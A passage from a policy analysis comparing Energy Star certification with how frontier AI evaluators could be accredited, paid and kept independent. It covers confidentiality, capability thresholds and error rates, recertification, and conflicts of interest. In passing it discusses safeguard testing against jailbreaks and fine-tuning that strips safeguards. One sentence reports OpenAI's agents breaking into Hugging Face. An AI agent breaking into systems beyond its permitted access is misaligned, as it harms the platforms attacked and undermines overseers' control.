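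Whatever happened in this case, employees need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator. A confidentiality agreement between the developer and the evaluator does not settle this on its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison to handle communication, which would reduce confusion but could also let the developer filter what the evaluator hears. A better rule would let accredited evaluators interview staff without a manager present and protect employees who answer in good faith. The evaluator would keep the answers confidential, and the developer would have less reason to worry about private messages.

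### What accreditation could require

Accredited laboratories already have confidentiality duties under ISO/IEC 17025. They must make legally enforceable commitments to protect what they learn about a client, and tell the client in advance what they intend to publish. The confidentiality duties also cover their contractors and committee members. ISO/IEC 17065 places similar duties on certifiers. Under both standards, confidentiality is the default, with exceptions for disclosures that the law requires or a contract authorises.

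For frontier AI, the scheme owner would have to write the exceptions to confidentiality into the rules before an evaluation starts, as the EPA did when it gave itself access to laboratories' assessment documents.

**Staff and systems.** An accreditation body could build on good practice at METR, which sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename (METR, 2026). Only researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New staff go through background checks and practise responding to awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

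METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, from a widely used US scheme for checking information security. A Type I report covers whether controls are well designed on a particular date, but not how well they work over time. An accreditation body's assessors could test that by checking whether old accounts had actually been closed, or whether a researcher from another project could open the transcripts.

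Government security clearances would be useful for staff who handle classified intelligence or detailed biological results. Requiring them for everyone would be a poor policy, because they take time to obtain and may exclude foreign specialists from a field already short of people. Ordinary background checks should be enough for most black-box tests.

**Secure premises.** An evaluator can examine sensitive documents in a monitored room at the developer's offices, or run tests in a computing environment that lets no files out. Either arrangement reduces the risk of theft, but the developer may be able to watch the work and learn the test questions. The accreditation body should check that the developer cannot read the evaluator's questions or notes, and that both sides record who had access to what.

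A reporting rule like the FRONTIER Act's would give the regulator full reports. Under such a rule, government experts could have read the evidence redacted from METR's November assessment and judged it themselves. But holding these reports would make the regulator another target for thieves, so instructions for defeating a safeguard should go in a separate annex that very few people can read.

**Public summaries.** METR's terms of publication have varied from one project to the next. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that the four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Other projects gave the developer more power:

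| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Approve the disclosure of non-public evidence |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto publication or redact anything |
| Research acceleration, November | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had done so |

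An accreditation scheme could replace these separate bargains with one rule. Each summary would list what access the evaluator had, anything it asked for and did not get, the kinds of information removed, who removed them and why. The evaluator would also state which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, as METR did in November.

The summary should give the uncertainty along with the main finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's actual finding was about well-specified tasks and came with a wide range.

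The scheme would also need someone to settle disagreements about redactions, because the evaluator has an incentive to publish its best evidence and the developer to hide embarrassing facts along with real secrets. The scheme owner could choose a second accredited evaluator to read the full report and decide whether each redaction protected a real secret. If a necessary redaction made the public version misleading, the second evaluator could require a warning in the summary.

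## What pass mark could a certificate use, and how long would it hold?

A certifier compares a refrigerator's electricity use with a limit that the EPA published before the test. Frontier AI has few such limits. Developers write most of the important thresholds themselves and change them often.

### Efficiency limits and danger thresholds

A manufacturer wants its refrigerator to meet the Energy Star limit because the label helps sell it. An AI developer has mixed incentives about reaching a capability threshold, which marks a level of dangerous ability. The developer may well want the ability itself, since a model that is good at biology is useful to drug companies. But reaching the threshold brings extra work, which gives the developer a reason to find that its model falls just short.

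In the Frontier Model Forum's two-stage process, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can still go ahead if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. A certificate would therefore need separate results for how dangerous the model is without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates how developers write these thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Neither includes a test score, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations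 will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A scheme owner would have to turn "significantly help" into a set of tasks and a number, as the EPA does for refrigerators.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The February version dropped a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company still commits to some protections regardless of what competitors do, including filters and access controls for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, but a certifier cannot rely on a pass mark that the company under test is free to rewrite. Anthropic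 thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

A pass mark for safeguards would be closer to Energy Star's. Anthropic promises to keep its filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to block jailbreaks. Energy Star similarly ties its refrigerator limit to the federal minimum standard. Both minimums are set relative to a fixed reference, and the maker would be happy to exceed them. A scheme owner could express the minimum for filters in hours of expert attack, like the 300 hours in the Heron example, but would still have to decide how many hours were enough.

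### What the legal triggers decide

Some laws and bills do set numerical thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The June House draft's $500 million revenue test applied to revenue from the previous calendar year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

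| Threshold | Who sets it | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star refrigerator limit | EPA | Electricity used in a year | The product can carry the label |
| Anthropic's weapons thresholds | Anthropic | How much a model could help someone make a weapon | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Anthropic | Whether AI can replace researchers or double the pace of progress | More security, monitoring and alignment testing |
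| FRONTIER Act computing trigger | Congress | Operations used in training | The bill covers the model |
| June draft's revenue test | Congress | The developer's sales | The developer must hire a licensed verifier |

The legal triggers determine who has to follow the rules, but they don't measure how safe a model is. Similarly, Energy Star's main refrigerator limit applies from 7.75 cubic feet upwards, but a refrigerator's size doesn't show whether it is efficient. If a developer switched off its biological filters, its model would be more dangerous, but the amount of computing used to train it would be the same. Revenue is a reasonable test of whether a company can afford an audit, but it is an even weaker guide to a model's safety than training compute.

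The triggers can also miss dangerous models. The July bill replaced the $500 million test with thresholds for revenue and spending, and a developer must exceed both to count as large. A new company that spent $5 billion on a dangerous model before selling anything would have to publish a report about it, but would not have to hire an auditor.

The computing trigger will become less accurate as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider these efficiency gains when reviewing the thresholds, at least every two years, but only allows the thresholds to be raised. Raising the trigger would help if harmless models began to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, which would take another act of Congress.

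### Ten successes out of fifty

Suppose a scheme owner treated a model as dangerous if it could complete at least 25% of a certain class of hacking tasks. A laboratory gives a model 50 of these tasks, and the model completes 10, or 20%.

The 50 tasks are only a sample of those the laboratory could have set, so the model's true success rate may be higher or lower. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

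$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{50}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.11$$

The interval runs from about 9% to 31%, or from 10% to 34% by a more exact method. The model scored below the limit, but its true rate could easily be above it.

The certifier therefore needs a decision rule. The simplest is to compare the score with the limit and ignore the uncertainty. Any model with 12 or fewer successes would then pass, including this one. A rule with a safety margin might require the whole interval to be below 25%. With 50 tasks, that means no more than seven successes, so the certifier would treat this model as dangerous.

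To compare the rules, imagine that 100 models take the test. Ten are dangerous, with a true success rate of 30%, and the other 90 have a true rate of 15%.

| Rule | Dangerous models wrongly cleared | Other models wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clear at 12 successes or fewer | 2.2 of 10 | 2.7 of 90 |
| Clear at 7 successes or fewer | 0.07 of 10 | 43 of 90 |

The margin prevents about two wrong clearances but adds about 41 wrong flags, or roughly 19 for each wrong clearance prevented. It is worth having only if a wrong clearance is more than 19 times as bad as a wrong flag.

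A longer test would reduce both kinds of error. If the model still succeeded 20% of the time, the top of the interval would fall to 25% after about 250 tasks. The 200 extra tasks would have to be new, because running the same 50 five times would mostly show how reliably the model solves those 50. Writing that many realistic hacking tasks would be slow and expensive.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for the laboratory's choice of harness and token budget. A tenfold increase in the token budget has improved results on one of AISI's simulated attacks by up to 59%, and a gain of that size would raise this model from 20% to 32%. The scheme owner would need to allow for these choices separately.

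### What a mistake costs

Energy Star can give manufacturers the benefit of the doubt because a mistake does little harm. In the earlier example, the legal maximum for a refrigerator is 500 kWh a year and the Energy Star limit is 450. If a model that barely meets the legal maximum gets the label by mistake, it uses 50 kWh a year more than it should. At 17 cents per kWh, that costs its owner $8.50 a year, or about $100 over 12 years. It would take nearly 10 million of these refrigerators to waste $1 billion, the amount of damage at which a single AI incident would count as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act.

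But most wrongly cleared models would not cause a catastrophe, because someone would also have to misuse them successfully. Suppose a wrong flag costs a developer $5 million in delay and unnecessary safeguards. Nineteen times that is $95 million. If the worst likely outcome is $1 billion in damage, the safety margin is worthwhile only when a wrong clearance has at least about a one in ten chance of causing it. That chance seems high for a single model. For a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, a chance of about one in 10,000 would be enough.

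A scheme owner should therefore set different margins for different risks, with a much stricter one for biological weapons than for most hacking. A strict margin is easier to justify when a wrong flag does little harm, which is a good reason for a flag to trigger extra safeguards instead of an automatic ban.

### Anthropic's November statement

Laboratory tests can't show whether some thresholds have been met. Anthropic considers its research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so a measure that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

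Tests had already become less useful for judging whether AI could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's models had reached the ceiling of most tests of autonomy. Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

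On 10 November Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that Anthropic had met the research threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A document about Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, said Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

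No laboratory test of a current model could have certified the November finding, because the future models did not exist yet and the threshold concerns the pace of a whole company's research. Anyone checking the finding would also have to estimate how fast that research would have gone without AI. According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and the company's forecasts were among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

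Even so, Anthropic was right to let expectations count. By the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. On 2 November Anthropic had acknowledged noticing a past acceleration only afterwards, and a certifier who waited for test results would have the same problem. An auditor could still examine the assumptions behind forecasts and compare earlier forecasts with what happened.

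On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the move as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei said he could extend the pause "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which is also a pass mark, but one that nobody outside Anthropic could apply.

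### When the model changes

Energy Star certifies a family of refrigerators based on one test because engineers know which parts affect energy use. Developers know much less about which changes make an AI model more dangerous. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the customer only wanted better legal summaries.

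A family rule could still work if the laboratory tested the most capable version without safeguards, and tested the safeguards on the version where they were weakest. The certificate would cover only the versions on the developer's list.

The FRONTIER Act's counterpart to the EPA's rule on significant product changes is "substantial modification". Significant changes in how a developer deploys a model include adding a feature, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning or releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Such a change is a substantial modification if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is nearly circular, because the developer has to judge the risk to know whether it must assess it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

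Even good criteria would work only if the developer knew about the change. A duty to report changes would not have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters until somebody noticed it.

| Change | Closest Energy Star rule | What a certificate could require |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller or compressed version | Product family | Coverage only if the version is on the tested list |
| A new filter or looser settings | Significant change | New safeguard tests before release |
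| A new tool, such as control of a web browser | Significant change | New capability and safeguard tests with the tool |
| Fine-tuning by customers | None | Attempts to remove the safeguards through the fine-tuning service |
| A better harness built by someone else | None | An expiry date |

The last row has no equivalent in Energy Star because a refrigerator doesn't gain new capabilities after it is sold. An unchanged AI model can do more when someone builds a better harness, and its safeguards become weaker in practice when attackers share a new jailbreak. A certificate could therefore become wrong even if the developer changes nothing.

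The test would also need replacing once every new model solves all its tasks, because the laboratory would need harder ones to find out how far past the danger threshold a model has gone. The threshold itself should stay where it is. Energy Star tightens its limits when too many products meet them, but the amount of help a terrorist needs does not depend on how many models can provide it. Anthropic's policy allows for this by comparing the help a model gives with what would be available in a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

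### Six months or three?

The June House draft would have required licensed verifiers to audit large developers at least twice a year. Private certification already has a shorter cycle. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body (AICPA) and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's security controls with certification to AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that includes technical testing every quarter.

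If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, the next scheduled check comes on average three months later under the House draft and about six weeks later under AIUC-1. A developer that released a major model every three months could release and replace a model between two of the House draft's audits.

AIUC-1 and the draft assess different things, so AIUC-1's shorter cycle doesn't make it stricter. A quarterly test of a customer-service agent can repeat many of the same attacks and compare the results. The draft's verifiers would have had to judge how a whole company managed catastrophic risk, and reporting every three months would have left them little time to investigate. The draft's audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

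Neither interval is short enough to catch a dangerous change soon after it happens. The July bill keeps the six-month minimum but adds a faster process. If a verifier became convinced that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, because of new information, new abilities or a change to the model, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer would then have up to 21 days to send the Under Secretary a plan for fixing the problem, along with the verifier's opinion of the plan.

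An AI certificate could combine these approaches by expiring after six months, requiring new tests before any listed change took effect, and allowing laboratories to attack the publicly available service at any time. Quarterly attacks on safeguards seem reasonable because new jailbreaks appear often and the tests need only a customer account. Full capability tests could wait for a new model, a new tool or the expiry date.

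### Withdrawing a certificate

When a refrigerator model loses its label, the units already sold keep running. Withdrawing a certificate, if backed by law, could be far more effective for an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can restrict the model or switch it off for every customer at once.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards and train it further. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would apply to modified versions of a restricted model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. However, an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. It probably wouldn't bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone, or most people abroad.

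Withdrawing an open model's certificate would therefore serve mainly as a warning. It could lead cloud companies to stop hosting the model and customers to stop building on it, and it might keep the developer from releasing a similar one. It would do little to stop an attacker who already had a copy.

The certifier would therefore have to decide before the weights were released, and assume that attackers would remove every safeguard. The only useful pass mark would be a limit on the model's capabilities, including those an attacker could add through fine-tuning. The safety margin should also be wider than for a hosted model, to allow for better harnesses in the years ahead. The July bill treats a release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, but it lets the developer publish its risk assessment at the same time as the weights, too late for anyone to act on it.

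Energy Star's practice of retesting products already on the market carries over well to open models, because any laboratory can download the exact model and retest it without the developer's help.

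## Who pays the evaluators, and is the market large enough?

Somebody has to pay for testing a model, even when any laboratory can download it. In Energy Star, manufacturers pay the certifiers that judge their products. AI developers could do the same, but there are so few of them that each would have far more power over its evaluators than a manufacturer has over its certifiers.

### Why it matters who pays

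The standard warning about auditors' conflicts of interest is Arthur Andersen's work for Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. The FRONTIER Act would forbid fees that depend on an audit's result, but a large consulting contract can influence an auditor even if the fees don't depend on the result.

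An evaluator's staff can have their own conflicts of interest. Many people who are qualified to test frontier models used to work for a developer, and Koivula and Tlaie note that these former employees often can't sell their shares in the company for some time. Others may hope to work for a developer later.

Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer depends on it for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may avoid awkward findings because they also want access to the next model. Changing who pays would therefore solve only part of the problem.

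### How Energy Star limits the conflict

Energy Star doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it makes leniency harder to hide. Laboratories must keep impartiality records, which accreditation bodies check. They must also report any major change in their ownership or key managers within 30 days, under the EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Laboratories*. This would alert the agency if, for example, a manufacturer bought the laboratory that tested its products.

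Certifiers must accept applicants of any size and tell the EPA about manufacturers that don't cooperate with retesting. They must also report a certification error within two business days of discovering it.

Retesting is probably the strongest of these controls, because it can show that a favourable result was wrong even if the paperwork was in order. But the certifier that approved a product often arranges the retest, and a failure may embarrass both the certifier and its client. The EPA can audit certifiers and choose some of the models for retesting, which reduces this problem. Publishing the failure rate for each certifier's randomly chosen models would reduce it further, since a lenient certifier should have more failures than its competitors.

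### The wood-heater programme

A separate EPA programme for wood heaters, such as wood and pellet stoves, shows what can happen when nobody enforces rules like these. A manufacturer has its heater tested at an EPA-approved laboratory, and a third-party certifier confirms that the laboratory did the test properly. The EPA then issues a certificate of compliance, which the manufacturer needs to sell the heater legally. Since May 2020, the emissions limit has been 2.0 or 2.5 grams of fine particles an hour, depending on the fuel used in the test.

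The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (22 May 2024) disclosed that one laboratory had certified its own test report. The EPA approved the application even though it defines the certifier as "an independent third party", and the manufacturer sold thousands of improperly certified heaters. The agency noticed only after rival manufacturers complained, and even then it did not revoke the certificate or the laboratory's approval.

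The inspector general found other failures too:

- A laboratory departed from the approved test method and the application disclosed this, but the EPA still certified the products. It later told the manufacturer that the tests were invalid, and the manufacturer agreed to new ones.
- A manufacturer advertised a heater as 75% efficient when the test had shown 70%. The higher figure would have let buyers claim a federal tax credit. The EPA sent an e-mail telling the manufacturer to stop, got no response and did nothing more.
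- A manufacturer sold about 4,321 heaters through one retailer before it had a certificate, including 859 before the laboratory had even started the test.

These findings came from an investigation that began in February 2022. Investigators questioned manufacturers and retailers, and collected photographs and documents from customers and former employees of a retailer that sold heaters over the legal limit. They followed up particular cases rather than a random sample, so the findings do not show how common such failures were. The report also doesn't say whether the heaters in the self-certification case exceeded the limit. An earlier report, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA’s Residential Wood Heater Program Does Not Provide Reasonable Assurance* (2023), concluded that the programme did not reliably ensure proper testing and certification before heaters reached consumers.

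In 2024 the inspector general suggested that the EPA warn applicants about criminal penalties for false statements and refer all fraud allegations to the inspector general's office. The office also wanted written procedures for checking certifiers' certificates, withdrawing laboratories' approval and revoking heaters' certificates. It suggested that EPA staff compare the laboratory's account with the manufacturer's during inquiries.

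None of these suggestions would change who pays. The EPA could already withdraw a laboratory's approval but had not done so. An AI scheme should therefore set its owner a deadline for acting on a known breach, as well as requiring evaluators to be independent. The scheme's software could also reject any application that names the same organisation as both laboratory and certifier.

### A handful of clients

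Energy Star has about 1,500 manufacturers and more than 20 certifiers, an average of up to about 75 manufacturers per certifier, so most certifiers could probably survive losing one manufacturer. The laboratories may be less secure, because there are more than 500 of them, or only about three manufacturers per laboratory, and manufacturers own some of them. But an independent laboratory can also sell other tests, such as electrical safety tests.

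Khan counts about five frontier AI developers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK's AISI had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

By a rough calculation, basic audits would bring in little money. Suppose that five developers each release four major models a year and buy an AAL-1 audit, the most limited kind, for each. At $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, the market would be worth $6 million to $12 million a year. If an evaluator needs $300,000 a year per employee for pay, computing and overheads, that would support 20 to 40 people, or about one organisation the size of METR. If every audit were an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, the market would support about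 67 people.

If several evaluators shared such a small market, any of them could close after losing one developer as a client. Evaluators with only one or two clients would be the most tempted to be lenient. Deeper audits would bring in more money, but they would need more specialists than the field now has.

The six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of December will all be looking at the same time, and some may turn to larger firms. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many evaluations consider only performance and don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary. A firm of that size could afford to lose a developer as a client,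 but it might also hope to sell the developer other services, which was the problem at Andersen.

### How evaluators are funded now

Evaluators get money from donors, governments and the developers themselves. METR relies mainly on donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

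METR used to have a looser rule on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half its funding. In the same post, Barnes gave free model access as an example of a conflicting incentive. Several developers provided it continuously, even when METR was not evaluating their models. If a developer stopped, METR would have to pay for the tokens or do less research.

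Relying on donations also limits how fast an evaluator can grow. Barnes said that fundraising constrained METR's recruitment to some degree, especially because AI companies' pay was rising so quickly. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work". This is reasonable, since a field that depends on charity will struggle to keep specialists whom developers want to hire.

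A large donor can also have as much influence as a large client. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants of about $26 million in 2026 from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, to Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress and runs benchmarks. This disclosure lets readers consider whether the donor affected any results, though it doesn't show that it did. But an evaluator that replaced its only client with a single donor would still be in trouble if that donor stopped funding it.

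Refusing developers' money has not protected METR from doubts about its independence. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators of that incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had finished. Others in the field reply that AI research has always been a small community and that developers' former employees are well suited to evaluate models. Both points are fair, and changing how evaluators are paid would not alter either.

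### Five remedies

Each of the main proposals deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The developer's control over payment | A levy, and an organisation to manage it |
| Assignment by a public body | The developer's choice of evaluator | Officials may choose badly or for political reasons |
| Limit on income from one client | The evaluator's fear of losing that client | Small specialists may be unable to comply |
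| Rotation | Relationships that become too comfortable | Each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems |
| Rules against shopping | Developers dropping strict evaluators | Developers may commission fewer voluntary tests |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on 2025 spending, they estimate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million per company. Five companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million a year, many times the cost of the basic audits in the earlier calculation, so a much smaller levy would be enough to start with.

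A levy based on capital spending would charge a developer that rents its computers less than one that buys them, so total spending on computing would be a fairer basis. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to manage the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial capital, but the Forum represents the developers. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company that disliked an evaluation could also stop paying, which a levy set by law would prevent.

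Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers, regulators or large business customers could pay for audits. They don't recommend any one model yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

A fund would do much less good if the developer still chose the evaluator. GAO's undercover test showed the value of letting the programme choose. A public body could draw an evaluator at random from those qualified for the test and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. The random draw would make it harder for officials to send a friendly evaluator to a favoured company. But if only two laboratories can run a biological test, the developer will usually know what to expect from both.

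Limiting the share of income an evaluator can get from any one client suits Energy Star's certifiers better than AI specialists. An evaluator that earned the same amount from each of five developers would get 20% of its income from each. To keep each share below 15%, it would need at least seven equal sources of income, so it would have to find other clients or donors. The limit would therefore favour large general firms over the small teams that currently have the most experience. For now, it would be better to require evaluators to publish the share of income they get from each client, and to introduce a limit once there are more clients.

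Koivula and Tlaie would require evaluators to give up a client after a set period, just as listed companies in the United Kingdom must change auditors. This would reduce the value of staying on good terms with a developer, and a new evaluator might notice something the previous one missed. But an evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and if only three evaluators are qualified, each can expect the developer to come back eventually. Replacing the evaluator's lead staff every few years would cost less and still break up some of their friendships with the developer's staff.

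People also move between AI developers and evaluators. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before such moves, but a strict rule would make hiring harder in a field already short of people. An evaluator could instead hire the person immediately but keep them off any work on their former employer for a year or two.

Anthropic's June framework called for rules against shopping among evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent it. Those terms could require a developer to register each formal evaluation before it starts and to give a public reason for ending one early. The scheme would also need a shared list of refusals, like Energy Star's.

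These rules would be cheap and wouldn't require a large market. They should apply only to evaluations meant to support a certificate or a public claim. If developers had to register every informal test, they might ask outsiders for help less often and discover problems later.

A pooled fund that also assigned the evaluators would probably do the most good, because it would address developers' two biggest sources of influence, paying evaluators and choosing them. Developers would still control access to their models, but the law could require them to provide the models and enough free tokens for any assigned evaluation. Evaluators would then no longer have to worry about losing free access.

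### Why would a developer take part?

Manufacturers join Energy Star because the label helps them sell products. In its 2025 filing, the EPA reported that nearly 90% of Americans recognised the label. More than 840 utilities, state and local governments and non-profits used it in efficiency programmes, which reached about 97% of households. Many of these programmes offer rebates, so a refrigerator without the label can cost the buyer more. US law also generally requires federal agencies to buy Energy Star products or similarly efficient ones.

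Manufacturers seem to think the benefits are worth the trouble. In joint comments on the filing, five trade associations, including those for home appliances and consumer technology, told the EPA that the reporting and record-keeping requirements were reasonable. They did not address the cost of laboratory tests, but they supported the programme as a whole.

An AI label would probably affect sales less than the Energy Star label does. Someone who buys an efficient refrigerator gets the lower electricity bill, but someone who pays more for a model that is less likely to help a terrorist gets only a tiny share of the benefit, because an attack would mostly harm other people. Business customers may value a certificate for reliability or data security, which affect them directly. This supports Fathom's view that a voluntary system suits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones.

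**Liability protection.** A government could offer certified developers some protection from lawsuits, as NTIA suggested in 2024. Suppose a developer faces a one in 1,000 chance each year of owing $10 billion in damages. Full protection would be worth an average of $10 million a year, ten times the price of a $1 million audit. This would give the developer a strong reason to get certified, but just as much reason to look for a lenient evaluator, so protection on this scale should be available only if someone else chooses the evaluator. Protection could also be partial. For example, a court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims showed otherwise.

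Insurers could charge less to developers that pass a credible evaluation. They are also good candidates to choose and pay evaluators, because an insurer that relies on a lenient evaluator may have to pay for the resulting harm. But an insurer with a $500 million policy limit loses the same amount whether an incident causes $1 billion or $100 billion in damage, so it has little reason to pay for extra evaluation of the worst cases. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks are harder to insure than most car accidents because they could affect many places at once. They think insurance will work only if the law clearly makes developers liable for harm.

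Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence. They also want public contracts to require explicit insurance against AI risks. Procurement rules may be the easiest incentive to introduce, since a government can set conditions in its own contracts without regulating the whole industry. A large contract could easily justify a $1 million audit. However, an agency that needs the best available model has few suppliers, and may waive the audit requirement rather than go without the model.

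The White House still expects the industry to make its own arrangements. One official told Curi that the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want". Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' voluntary disclosures but said that relying on their goodwill was not enough. He is probably right about catastrophic risks, because developers have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide, and a label or cheaper insurance is unlikely to persuade those with the most to hide.

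## Who would accredit the evaluators?

A fund that drew evaluators at random would still need someone to decide which ones were qualified. Energy Star leaves that decision to accreditation bodies, whose assessors know enough about refrigerator tests to spot a bad one. Most people who could do the same for frontier AI already work for a developer, an evaluator or a government institute, so they would often be judging a rival or a business partner.

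### Finding the assessors

The work would not take many people. Suppose a country has 12 evaluators, and four assessors visit each one for four weeks a year. That is 192 person-weeks, or about four full-time jobs. But four people couldn't know enough about biology, hacking and loss of control to judge specialists in all of them. An accreditation body would do better to borrow 24 experts for eight weeks a year each.

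Those experts would work elsewhere for the rest of the year, which would create conflicts of interest. A METR employee who assessed Apollo Research would be judging a competitor for staff and access. A biologist employed by a developer might learn the secret questions that a laboratory uses to test that developer's models.

University researchers look more promising. Brundage and colleagues want to train professors and graduate students as auditors. Some of them could become assessors instead, though graduate students may hope to work for a developer later. The European Union has already recruited outside AI experts, appointing 60 in June, as Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

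Assessors also need an agreed description of good work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes one starting point, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard AEF-1. It gives evaluators a checklist for showing that they had enough independence, access and transparency. An assessor could check much of this from contracts and records, but would still need another way to judge whether an attack on a biological filter was skilful.

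### Four candidates

| | Existing accreditation bodies | CAISI, under the June House draft | California's Government Operations Agency | A new oversight board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can withdraw accreditation, but can't make anyone use an accredited evaluator | Would license evaluators that large developers must hire | Will designate evaluators that developers may hire | Could accredit and fine auditors, if a law allowed it |
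| Expertise | Laboratory procedures | Testing frontier models | Must consult outsiders | Specialists on better pay than government offers |
| Funding | Fees from the bodies they accredit | $100 million a year for three years, for all its work | No money in the law itself | Several sources, not yet specified |
| Main threat to independence | Competition for clients | Political control, and its own role as a tester | Political control | Capture by AI companies or auditors |

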